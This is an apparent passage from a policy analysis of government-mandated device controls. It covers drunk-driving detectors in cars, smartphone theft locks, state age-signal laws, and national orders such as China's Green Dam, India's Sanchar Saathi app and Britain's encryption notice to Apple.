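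| Driver | Trips a year | Car stops the driver | Car lets the driver go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired | 127 million | 127 million | 127,000 |

The detector would catch nearly every impaired driver, but almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Someone who made three trips a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year. Wrong stops would outnumber right ones unless the detector misjudged no more than about one sober trip in 1,800.

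NHTSA's own estimate is lower: it says that 99.9 per cent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. It does not show how it calculated this range. With 227 billion trips, an error rate of one in a thousand gives hundreds of millions of errors, and reaching the agency's range would require accuracy of roughly 99.99 per cent or better. NHTSA may have made a further assumption or a mistake.

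The two estimates also come from different years and methods. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated the number of trips from a 2022 driving survey, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated the number of impaired episodes for 2020. If the true number of impaired trips were twice as high, correct stops would slightly outnumber mistaken ones. But the number of sober drivers stopped, which is what the public would notice, would hardly change.

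Applying a single error rate to all sober drivers probably overstates how often an alcohol sensor would be wrong. A person who has drunk nothing is far below the legal limit, so a good sensor should rarely flag them. Most of its mistakes would involve people who had been drinking and were close to 0.08, where NHTSA says the error rate is still unacceptably high. According to the findings in section 24220, 68 per cent of the crashes that led to drunk-driving deaths in 2019 involved a driver at 0.15 or above. A sensor that reacted only at that level could catch many of the worst cases with far fewer false positives. But the law's definition of an alcohol sensor refers to the legal limit, so such a sensor would not seem to qualify.

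A second test would help if the errors were random. A detector that wrongly stopped one sober driver in a thousand, and one in a thousand of those again on the retest, would refuse only about 227,000 sober trips a year. But if a drunk passenger's breath or an unusual way of driving caused the first error, it might well cause the second. NHTSA has asked for evidence on how long a car should wait before a retest.

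The agency says it knows of no technology whose maker even claims to come close to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

### Lives saved and drivers stranded

The case for the mandate starts with the number of deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all traffic deaths. Campaigns and police enforcement helped cut the toll after the 1970s, but NHTSA says progress has stalled. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) puts the current toll at 32 deaths a day and argues that passive detectors in every new car would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Most victims' families had no chance to influence the driver's decision, but a detector could act before the car moved.

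MADD attributes its estimate to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Section 24220 cites a similar estimate from the institute, of more than 9,400 lives saved a year. That is about 93 per cent of the 10,142 deaths recorded in 2019. Savings would be that large only if few detectors failed, few owners disconnected them and few drunk people drove older cars, so the figure is better read as an upper limit. Because the requirement would apply only to new cars, the benefit would also take many years to build up.

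But even a fraction of that benefit would be large. If the detectors saved 9,400 lives and wrongly stopped 227 million trips, there would be about 24,000 wrong stops for each life saved. Many people would accept that ratio if a wrong stop meant waiting two minutes for a retest, but probably not if it meant missing work or being stuck in a car park at night.

Refusing to drive could be dangerous even when the driver really is impaired. NHTSA gives the example of a camper who has been drinking and needs to drive away from an approaching wildfire. A drunk person whose car will not start might also walk home along the road and be hit, or ask a sober friend to start the car and then take the wheel. NHTSA has asked whether cars should have an emergency override, perhaps with a speed limit. An override would also reduce the harm from false positives, but drunk drivers could use it when there was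 no emergency, and the agency has no obvious way to prevent that.

Choosing a safe response is harder when a car detects impairment during a trip than when it can refuse to start. The car could slow down, stop in its lane or pull over to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane might cause the crash the system is meant to prevent. Pulling over is safer, but the car must be able to find a gap in traffic and steer itself through it. This is a disadvantage of cameras, which usually can't detect impairment until someone has started driving, and an advantage of an alcohol sensor that works before the car moves.

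Owners might also remove the detector, as many did with the interlock, and people who regularly drive drunk would have a strong reason to learn how. Federal law prohibits dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA has said that this ban does not apply to vehicle owners, though state laws may still prohibit them from doing it.

Public opinion looks more favourable than in 1974, though drivers have not yet lived with the device. In a small survey by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, 63.4 per cent of respondents supported the law. Most people now disapprove of drunk driving, whereas few wore seat belts when the interlock was introduced. But support may not last if the device wrongly stops even a few sober drivers, and NHTSA warns that the public may lose the benefits if the systems cannot precisely distinguish impaired drivers from sober ones.

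### The "kill switch" dispute

Section 24220 requires the car itself to detect impairment and respond. Opponents call this a "kill switch", a phrase that usually suggests somebody can shut a device off from a distance, as with the theft locks on phones. The section does not give the police or any other agency a way to switch a car off. It also does not require an internet connection, location tracking or government access to data, as Carscoops' *Congress Keeps Car Kill Switch Alive As GOP Splits* points out.

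In July 2026, claims spread online that the government would start shutting down cars in 2027. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's (2026) *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* both rejected them. No rule exists, so no car has to have the technology in 2027.

The critics have a point about the term "kill switch", since the law requires equipment that can stop a car against the driver's wishes. The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* argues that fact-checkers who called the label false then described a system that disables the vehicle. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who has led the opposition in the House, wrote that "Your dashboard should not be judge, jury, and executioner". He objects that a machine could stop an innocent driver who has no immediate way to appeal, and this objection applies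 whether or not anyone else can control the car.

The privacy objection is harder to dismiss than the claim about remote shut-off. MADD says the technology is not a surveillance tool and does not rely on collecting or storing driving data. The systems could work that way, but section 24220 does not forbid manufacturers to record what the sensors find or to share it with insurers or the police. Section 24209 of the same law, which deals with cameras that detect distracted drivers, requires any resulting rule to include appropriate privacy and data security safeguards, but section 24220 has no such clause. NHTSA could still add protections, and in 2024 it asked whether it should prohibit cameras from recording certain images.

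### Votes in Congress

Massie has twice tried to block funding for the rule. The House rejected his first attempt in November 2023 by 229 votes to 201, with 19 Republicans joining 210 Democrats against it. It rejected the second in January 2026 by 268 to 164, with 57 Republicans voting no. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* noted that the requirement therefore remained in effect.

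Opponents did better in committee on 3 June 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block funds for the rule (Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). Republicans Michael Cloud and Celeste Maloy had proposed the amendment with Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez. Cloud said that taxpayers should not fund a system that treats every law-abiding driver as a suspect. MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, replied that the vote was a victory for "years of inaccurate claims" and would replace the requirement with a possible study.

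Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole transport and housing funding bill the next morning by 34 votes to 27. The bill covers one fiscal year, so its funding ban would delay the rule without repealing section 24220. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, wants to repeal the requirement itself. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reports that Perry's No Kill Switches in Cars Act cites privacy and cost.

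*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 NHTSA had still not formally proposed or issued a rule. The agency says it remains committed to one, but its February report gave no date.

Some manufacturers may install the technology before any rule requires it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering whether to use its own car rating programme to tell buyers which models have impaired-driving technology. Manufacturers that install it early could begin by having the car warn the driver or limit its speed, and learn how often the detectors are wrong before anyone has to rely on one to start a car.

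## Theft locks on phones and age signals in operating systems

Opponents of the drunk-driving law call its detector a "kill switch", a term that better fits the theft locks smartphones have had for more than a decade. In 2014 Minnesota and California passed laws requiring smartphones to have a function that makes them useless to a thief. In 2025 California passed a law requiring operating systems, from January 2027, to request the age of a device's main user and send apps that person's age bracket.

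Both mandates are state laws, but they have effects well beyond those states. Phone makers have little reason to leave the theft lock out of phones sold in other states, and California's age law applies to anyone whose operating system Californians use, wherever the programmers live.

### A lock that survives a reset

A thief who erases an ordinary phone can set it up again and sell it. A theft lock prevents this by keeping a record of ownership outside the phone. Apple's version, Activation Lock, works in four steps:

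1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on the service that finds lost phones. Apple's servers record that the phone belongs to that account.
2. A thief erases the phone. This removes the owner's data but leaves Apple's record unchanged.
3. When somebody tries to set up the phone again, it contacts Apple, and the server finds the record.
4. The phone asks for the owner's password and will not finish setting up without it.

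The lock makes a stolen phone less valuable, but a thief can still sell the parts or trick the owner into revealing the password. The lock can also stop an honest buyer from using the phone if the seller forgot to remove it from their account.

### The Minnesota and California laws

Minnesota's law came first, in May 2014. It required smartphones made from 1 July 2015 to come with an antitheft function or be able to download one free of charge, a rule still in force in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025). The act published by the Minnesota Legislature also required manufacturers, operating system providers and phone companies to report by January 2015 on what a basic antitheft tool should do. To make stolen phones harder to sell, the law barred retailers from paying cash for used ones, according to the Associated Press' *MN “kill switch” bill signed into law*.

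California went further that August. Its law required phones to come with a lock that could "withstand a hard reset or operating system downgrade", as quoted in The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014). A hard reset returns a phone to its factory state, and a downgrade installs an older system, which might lack the lock. The lock had to disable calls, texts, web browsing and apps for anyone but the authorised user. It did not have to disable 911 calls or emergency alerts, according to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017).

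The phone had to prompt the buyer to turn on the lock during set-up, which E-Commerce Times' *California Lays Down the Kill-Switch Law* described loosely as the lock being on by default. Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014) explains that buyers could also disable the lock, provided they had been told what it was for. Owners therefore kept control, but the lock was much harder to overlook than the V-chip, which did nothing until a parent found it in a menu.

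### From opposition to compliance

Minnesota passed its law despite industry opposition, according to Henson's *Can ‘Kill Switch’ Laws Put An End To Smartphone Thefts?* But CTIA, the wireless companies' trade association, was already encouraging its members to introduce theft locks by mid-2015, while warning that separate state laws would stifle innovation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. The two laws were easy to reconcile because a phone with the built-in lock that California required would also satisfy Minnesota's law.

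EFF opposed the California bill too. In a letter to the legislature, EFF (2014) agreed that antitheft technology could help but pointed out that it already existed, on Apple's phones for example. In a post about the letter, it added a more general reason: "Technology is fast; the law is slow." This is a good argument against a law that prescribes a particular circuit or program. California's law mostly described what the lock had to achieve and let manufacturers decide how, so it was less likely to hold them to an outdated design.

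### What theft figures can show

Supporters expected the laws to cut theft sharply. Joe Atkins, a Minnesota legislator, called his state's law "a vaccine" for an epidemic of phone theft. Even a steep fall in thefts after 2014 would not show that the laws caused it. Apple had introduced its lock before either state acted, so some of the benefit would have come before the July 2015 deadline. The laws also covered only newly made phones, so their effect would have spread slowly as people replaced old ones. Changes in policing, second-hand prices and victims' willingness to report thefts could also have affected the totals.

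Comparing phones with and without the lock in the same city and the same months would be more informative, because most of those other causes would affect both groups. But this would measure the effect of the lock, not the laws. The laws made a difference only for phones that would otherwise have had no lock or would have got one later. Some of that difference may have come before the laws were in force, because manufacturers could anticipate them.

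The theft lock had an advantage over most mandated controls because it works against a thief rather than the owner. A banknote detector or a firmware lock has to resist someone who owns the machine and has unlimited time with it, whereas a phone's owner wants the theft lock to work and knows the password. However, anyone who takes over the owner's account or the company's servers could use the lock to shut the owner out of the phone.

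### From a birth date to an age bracket

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), information about the user goes to other companies, and the user may get nothing in return. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 13 October 2025. Large technology companies supported it, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*.

Legislators wanted to avoid the drawbacks of checking ages separately on every app and website. *AB 1856* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these drawbacks. A child can easily type a false birth date. Identity documents are more reliable, but users would have to send them to dozens of companies, and many teenagers have none. Software that estimates age from a face or behaviour needs a lot of personal data and is least reliable near the ages that matter, such as 13 and 18.

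The law instead has the operating system ask once. The amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets out this sequence:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks the account holder, who is supposed to be an adult, for the birth date or age of the device's primary user.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
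3. When the user downloads and launches an app, the developer requests the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer treats the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age and applies whatever other laws protect people of that age.

Some duties towards children depend on whether a company actually knows that a user is a child, so a company could benefit from not asking. The new law's final step closes this loophole by treating a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must go by that information instead.

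An app receives only the age bracket, not the birth date. But if a child opens the app every day, its developer could work out the child's birthday from the day the bracket changes. The law forbids developers to share the signal for purposes beyond those the law requires, which limits the harm but does not stop developers from working out the birthday.

Devices set up before 2027 must offer the age question by July 2027. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company $250 million.

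### Who provides Linux?

The original law applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose computing device. That describes Apple or Microsoft well but fits Linux badly, because many separate groups, some of them volunteers, assemble their own versions of this free operating system. Such a group may have no revenue to pay a fine and may not know who uses its software. Anyone could also delete the age question from the code and share the changed version. According to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026), device-level age signals assume "an identifiable operator who can be held accountable".

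Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the original law, also carried the bill that amended it, AB 1856. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0, and became law on 10 September 2026. It excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. CyberInsider expects this to cover common Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. The bill also limits the duty to operating systems that have an account set-up feature.

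The wording may exempt more than Wicks intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it exempts the distributor, not just the free software, and that distributing a single open-source application might be enough to qualify. Microsoft and Google both distribute some, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android, though a court would probably resist a reading that freed the companies the law was written to cover. EFF raised the more practical question of what happens when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product.

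### Three versions of the age signal

Colorado and Illinois passed similar laws in 2026. All three states rely on the age the account holder enters, but they differ in how they treat free software.

| State | Operating systems must comply from | Exemption for open-source systems |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois | January 2028 | None |
| Colorado | July 2028 | Yes, if people may install modified versions |

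Colorado's bill had no exemption until Carl Richell, founder of the Linux computer company System76, worked with legislators to add one, according to Rudra (2026), in *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age*. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* (2026), a provider qualifies only if it places no technical or contractual restriction on installing modified versions. A company that published its code but locked its devices to the official version, as some router makers do, would therefore still have to send age signals. Colorado also limits the requirement to operating systems that run or come with a commercial app store, which should exclude many free systems even without the exemption.

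The signal has more immediate consequences in Illinois. When it identifies a minor, social media platforms must stop using the child's viewing history to choose what appears in the feed and may not send notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children*). The final version passed both chambers without a dissenting vote, despite opposition from the state's chamber of commerce, the film industry, the technology association TechNet and the American Civil Liberties Union.

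### Shared accounts and websites

When Governor Newsom signed California's law, he asked legislators to address complaints from streaming services and video game companies. A family may share one television account across several devices, so the age of a tablet's main user may not match the age of the person watching. The Motion Picture Association wanted services with family accounts to rely on their own records. Legislators instead clarified that the signal applies only to the device's primary user, and that an age a parent has given for a child's profile can override it.

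The association also wanted to let developers tell app stores to block minors from their apps. The Assembly's privacy committee objected that any company could then avoid its legal duties by barring children, even from an app useful to them, and that parents would lose the choice.

Legislators also tried to extend the signal to websites through the browser. TechNet objected that app stores can relay a signal to apps, but websites have no comparable system. After the legislature dropped the website provision, EFF withdrew its opposition to the amending bill, though it still considers the 2025 law unconstitutional.

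### Will asking lead to checking?

EFF mainly fears that companies facing large fines will demand identity documents or face scans instead of just asking for a birth date. But under the law, an operating system provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the age turns out to be wrong, so it has little legal reason to check. Privacy groups disagree about the approach. In *Illinois passes Children’s Social Media Safety Act* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports the Illinois law, under which the device's main user reports their own age and the device shares only an age range.

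The greater pressure may come later, if the age signal proves unreliable. A parent who sets up a child's phone has a reason to enter the correct birth date, but a teenager who sets up their own can claim to be an adult, and the California law provides no way to detect the lie. If legislators found that many children had done this, they might well require proof of age.

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages and obtain parents' consent for minors (Hales, *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law while an appeal continues (Inside Privacy, *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026*, 2026). California's law requires much less of the companies that run the stores, which may explain why large technology companies supported it.

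App developers get less relief, because even when the store supplies a user's age, they have to write code to request it, decide what each age group may see and follow conflicting state rules, according to ACT | The App Association's *The ABCs of Age Verification in the United States* (2026). A single national rule could remove the conflicts. In July 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a federal Digital Age Assurance Act, which would also put the duty on operating system providers, according to The Jewish Press' *Bill to Protect Children Online Through New Age-Reporting Requirements* (2026).

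## National device mandates and global manufacturers

Conflicts between national rules are harder to resolve than conflicts between American state laws, because no legislature can settle them with one law. Phone and computer makers design most products once and sell them worldwide. When one country orders a feature, a manufacturer can build it into every unit, make a separate version for that country, withdraw a product or feature there, or refuse. Since 2003, manufacturers have responded in all four ways to orders from China, India, Britain, Russia and the European Union.

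### China's wireless standard

Early Wi-Fi equipment encrypted its traffic with a method that researchers soon learned to break. In 2003 China issued its own replacement, a national standard called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Under WAPI, a laptop and a wireless access point each present a certificate to a central server. Once the server verifies both certificates, the two devices agree on a key and start encrypting their traffic.

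China ordered wireless equipment sold there to comply with the standard from 1 June 2004. The standard addressed a real flaw in Wi-Fi, but foreign companies had good reasons to object to it. Its cipher was secret, like the one in the Clipper chip, so outsiders could not check its strength or look for a hidden weakness. Only eleven companies, all Chinese, had access to the standard, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, and might have had to reveal details of its own design.

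Intel, which was promoting laptops with built-in Wi-Fi, said it would not have compliant chips ready by the deadline. In March 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell and two other senior American officials wrote to the Chinese government to object. At trade talks in Washington that April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. On 24 June the IEEE, the engineering body behind Wi-Fi, ratified its own fix for Wi-Fi's security flaws, which gave manufacturers even less reason to adopt WAPI.

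China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. That would have made a later mandate easier to defend, because under world trade rules governments must base technical requirements on international standards where they can. China published the cipher in January 2006, but the voting national bodies of the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI that March. China resubmitted it in 2010 and withdrew it in 2011.

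WAPI returned through equipment authorization in about 2009, when Chinese regulators began approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi, but Apple released a version with both Wi-Fi and WAPI in 2010. Publication of the cipher had removed one of the main objections to WAPI, and phones that supported it could still join ordinary Wi-Fi networks. Most owners had no reason to use WAPI, since homes and cafés kept ordinary Wi-Fi. China therefore got its standard into phones without achieving the wholesale change in wireless security that it had ordered in 2004.

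### The Green Dam filter

In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered computer makers to supply a filtering program, Green Dam Youth Escort, with every new PC, including imports, sold in mainland China from 1 July. Manufacturers could install the program or include it on a disc, and buyers did not have to run it.

The ministry presented Green Dam as a way to protect children from pornography. The program checked web addresses against a blacklist and pictures for large areas of skin colour. It also monitored text typed in the browser and other programs, and could close the window if it found a phrase on its banned list, which included some political phrases.

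Three computer scientists at the University of Michigan, Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and J. Alex Halderman, examined Green Dam that June. In less than twelve hours, they found programming errors that would let any website a user visited take control of the computer, and a weakness in how the software updated its blacklists. The errors were ordinary and the developer could repair them, but the mandate would have made them unusually dangerous because a single attack would have worked on millions of new PCs.

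Chinese internet users ridiculed the program. The US commerce secretary and trade representative protested to Beijing on 24 June, and 22 business associations wrote to Premier Wen Jiabao. On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement, saying that some manufacturers needed more time. In August the minister said that people buying their own computers would not have to take Green Dam, although schools, internet cafés and other public places would still have it.

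Several manufacturers had already begun supplying the software, and the industry had not refused as a group. It is impossible to say which protest persuaded the ministry to back down. The government lost little by retreating, because China already blocked foreign websites in the network itself, where device owners could not uninstall the filter.

### India's five-day order

On 28 November 2025 India's Department of Telecommunications ordered phone makers and importers to preinstall a government app called Sanchar Saathi, or Communication Partner. The terms appear in the Ministry of Communications' *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025). Companies had 90 days to put the app on new phones and 120 days to report that they had done so. The app had to be easy to find when the owner first set up the phone, and none of its functions could be disabled or restricted.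 For phones already on their way to shops, companies had to try to add it through a software update.

Sanchar Saathi uses the IMEI, a number that identifies each phone to the mobile network. Buyers can enter it to check whether a second-hand phone is genuine or blacklisted as stolen. Owners can also report a lost phone or suspected fraud, and see which mobile connections are registered in their name. Criminals sometimes copy one phone's IMEI onto others, which makes it hard for the authorities to block the right device.

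These functions are useful, and anyone could already download the app. The order required government software on every new phone, whether or not the owner wanted it. The published terms do not make clear whether owners could have deleted it, but Dawn's *India revokes order to preload cybersecurity app on smartphones* (2025) describes the order as requiring an app that could not be deleted.

The government issued the order confidentially, and it became public on 1 December. The next day Kalra and Vengattil (2025), in *Apple to resist India order to preload state-run app*, reported that Apple did not plan to comply. According to their sources, Apple would tell the government that it followed no such mandates anywhere because they would create privacy and security problems for its operating system, but it did not intend to go to court or take a public stand. Samsung was then reviewing the order,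 and Dawn later reported that Samsung had not planned to comply either.

Industry sources complained that the government had consulted nobody. But a deputy telecom minister quoted in Storyboard18's *India reverses mandate for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi app on smartphones* (2025) said that other phone makers had joined a working group on the initiative, while Apple had not. Both accounts may be true, since a company can discuss an app without expecting an order to install it.

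Opposition politicians attacked the order as surveillance. Randeep Singh Surjewala, of the Congress party, asked in a notice to Parliament what legal authority the government had to require a "non-removable app" and warned that the app might contain a backdoor. Ministers defended the order on 2 December and abandoned it on 3 December, five days after issuing it.

The government said it no longer needed a mandate because the app was becoming popular without one, with 600,000 downloads since the day before. India has about 730 million smartphones, so those downloads reached fewer than one in a thousand of them. The protests and the companies' refusal are a more convincing explanation, though events moved so quickly that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

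### Later proposals in India

The week of the withdrawal, the government was also reviewing a telecom industry proposal to make phone manufacturers keep satellite location permanently on, according to Dawn's *India weighs greater phone-location surveillance; Apple, Google and Samsung protest* (2025). Apple, Google and Samsung opposed the proposal.

In January 2026 Reuters' *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026) described a package of 83 security standards that the government was considering making compulsory. According to the documents Reuters reviewed, manufacturers would have to:

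- Let designated Indian laboratories analyse their source code.
- Tell a government centre about major software updates before releasing them, and let it test them.
- Scan phones regularly for malicious software.
- Keep a year's record of system activity on each phone.
- Allow owners to uninstall preinstalled apps.

The last of these would be hard to reconcile with an order for a permanent government app. MAIT, the phone makers' trade association in India, objected to several of the others. It said that phones did not have room for a year of records, that frequent scanning would drain the battery and that security updates could not wait for officials. It called source code review impossible for reasons of "secrecy and privacy". Companies have a commercial interest in keeping their code secret, so this objection deserves less weight than the one about delaying security updates. The IT ministry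 denied that it was considering asking for source code but did not address the documents.

Also in January, the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, asked the IT ministry to talk to phone makers about preinstalling the Aadhaar app. Republic World's *Aadhaar App Preloaded on Every Phone* (2026) attributes this account to an internal MAIT email. *India drops proposal to mandate national ID app Aadhaar on smartphones* (Vengattil, Kalra and Acharya, 2026) reported in April that the ministry had consulted the industry and decided against a mandate. The proposal was the government's sixth attempt in two years to get a state app onto phones, and the industry had opposed all six. An unnamed official told the reporters that the ministry did not support preloading any app "unless it is considered very essential".

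### Britain's order to Apple

Britain sought access to data that Apple had made itself unable to read. Apple's iCloud service stores people's photos, notes and phone backups. Apple normally holds the encryption keys and can decrypt much of this material in response to a valid legal demand. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most of it on the user's own devices. Apple still holds the keys to email, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

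The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received one. Later that month Apple announced it was withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from British users. It did not give the notice as its reason, and the law would have forbidden it to. According to The Record, Apple repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key".

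New users in Britain still could not turn the setting on in November 2026. People who already had it on could keep it for the time being, but Apple says they will eventually have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts.

Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting. That account is incomplete, because Apple also challenged the government's powers in court. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing described an order covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world. If so, withdrawing the setting in one country would not have satisfied it.

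### American pressure and the second notice

President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying that the matter had greatly annoyed the US vice-president and the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data.

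Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing the government, writes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that the new order reportedly covered only "British users", a term nobody has publicly defined. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the United States had stopped pressing Britain to rescind the order, so American pressure seems to have protected Americans without removing the demand. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because of a "change in circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

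Secrecy made the dispute harder to follow and to contest. The British government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim from the public. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff but not Congress. The judges who heard the argument over secrecy included the letter in the evidence they set out (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

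On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, although the home secretary had argued that doing so would damage national security. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind the newspaper reports, so official confirmation would tell hostile readers little they did not know. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the home secretary had also offered no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025, when the tribunal made Apple's claim public, had done any harm. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal is unlikely to hear arguments on whether the notice is lawful before the first half of 2027.

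After the ruling the government defended the notice more openly. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help it had given for years. This is accurate for ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple holds, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to get back keys it had deliberately given up. Privacy International argues that any such change creates a weakness that hackers can exploit and encourages other governments to make the same demand. The tribunal will have to consider Apple's narrower legal question of whether the 2016 act lets ministers regulate a company's privacy features at all.

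### Russia's apps and Europe's charger

Apple's response to a Russian law somewhat qualifies its reported position in India that it followed no preinstallation mandate anywhere. The law, which took effect in April 2021, required new phones, tablets, computers and smart televisions to come with Russian software, such as browsers, maps and antivirus programs. Apple agreed to show Russian users a list of Russian apps when they set up a phone, and users could choose to install the apps or decline.

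This arrangement gave Russian developers a prominent place on the phone, which was the law's stated purpose. But the apps came from Apple's store under its usual rules, and owners did not have to install them. Apple could therefore say that it had complied with the law without giving a government program special access to the phone.

In August 2025 Russia ordered the preinstallation of MAX, a state-backed messaging app, on all phones and tablets. Critics say the authorities could use it to track people, Dawn reports. MAX is closer to what Indians feared from Sanchar Saathi than the map and browser apps Russia required in 2021 were. Apple's earlier compromise is a poor guide to how it would respond to the MAX order, because it stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022.

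A 2022 European Union directive required phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices sold in the EU to charge through a USB-C socket from 28 December 2024, and laptops from April 2026. The EU wanted people to be able to reuse chargers instead of buying a new one with each device. Unlike the controls in the other cases, the rule neither restricts nor exposes what the owner does, but it is useful for comparison because it changed hardware that Apple sold everywhere. The directive amended the Radio Equipment Directive, which also contains the unused provision on radio software.

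Apple, which used its own Lightning connector, argued that requiring a single socket would stifle innovation, but it complied. The iPhone 15, released in September 2023, had a USB-C socket in every country, more than a year before the EU's deadline. Apple's argument may yet prove right, because a company with a better socket would have to persuade the EU to allow it before selling phones there with only that socket. But people who already owned USB-C chargers benefited immediately.

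### Why some orders prevailed

The table compares the cases on two of the most likely explanations: American government support for the companies and protest in the country that issued the order.

| Order | American pressure | Strong domestic protest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI, 2004 | Yes | No | China suspended it |
| Green Dam, 2009 | Yes | Yes | China dropped it for privately owned PCs |
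| Russian apps, 2021 | Little or none | No | Apple offered the apps at set-up |
| USB-C, 2022 | Little or none | No | Apple changed its phones worldwide |
| British notice, 2025 | Yes | Some | Britain reportedly narrowed it; Apple is still challenging it |
| Sanchar Saathi, 2025 | None reported | Yes | India withdrew it |

Both explanations fit fairly well, but there are too few cases to rely much on either alone. India withdrew the Sanchar Saathi order without any reported American intervention, although American lobbying had helped to reverse an Indian rule on laptop imports the year before. In Britain, American support won Apple only part of what it wanted. A company's home government also has its own interests. In the 1990s the American government used export rules to press American firms for access to encrypted data, but in 2025 it was defending Americans' data from access by another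 government. China has likewise questioned the American chipmaker Nvidia about possible backdoors in equipment sold to Chinese buyers.

Domestic protest clearly made it politically harder for the governments to keep Green Dam and Sanchar Saathi. It mattered less to the Aadhaar proposal, which Indian officials dropped after consulting the industry and before issuing any order. Company opposition does not always succeed in India. According to Reuters, the government imposed strict testing on security cameras despite heavy lobbying because it feared Chinese spying. Manufacturers probably find it harder to defeat a rule when the public sees them as the risk.

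Market size explains little about which governments got their way. China and India both backed down, although China was the world's second-largest PC market in 2009 and India is now the second-largest for smartphones. Russia, a much smaller market, got at least a version of what it ordered. A company's position in the market may matter more. Apple has only about 5 per cent of Indian phone sales, against 19 per cent for Xiaomi and 15 per cent for Samsung, so it had fewer current sales at risk. But it also faced an Indian antitrust case that it said could bring a fine of up to $38 billion. India also wants Apple to make more phones there, which Vengattil and colleagues see as a limit on what the government can demand.

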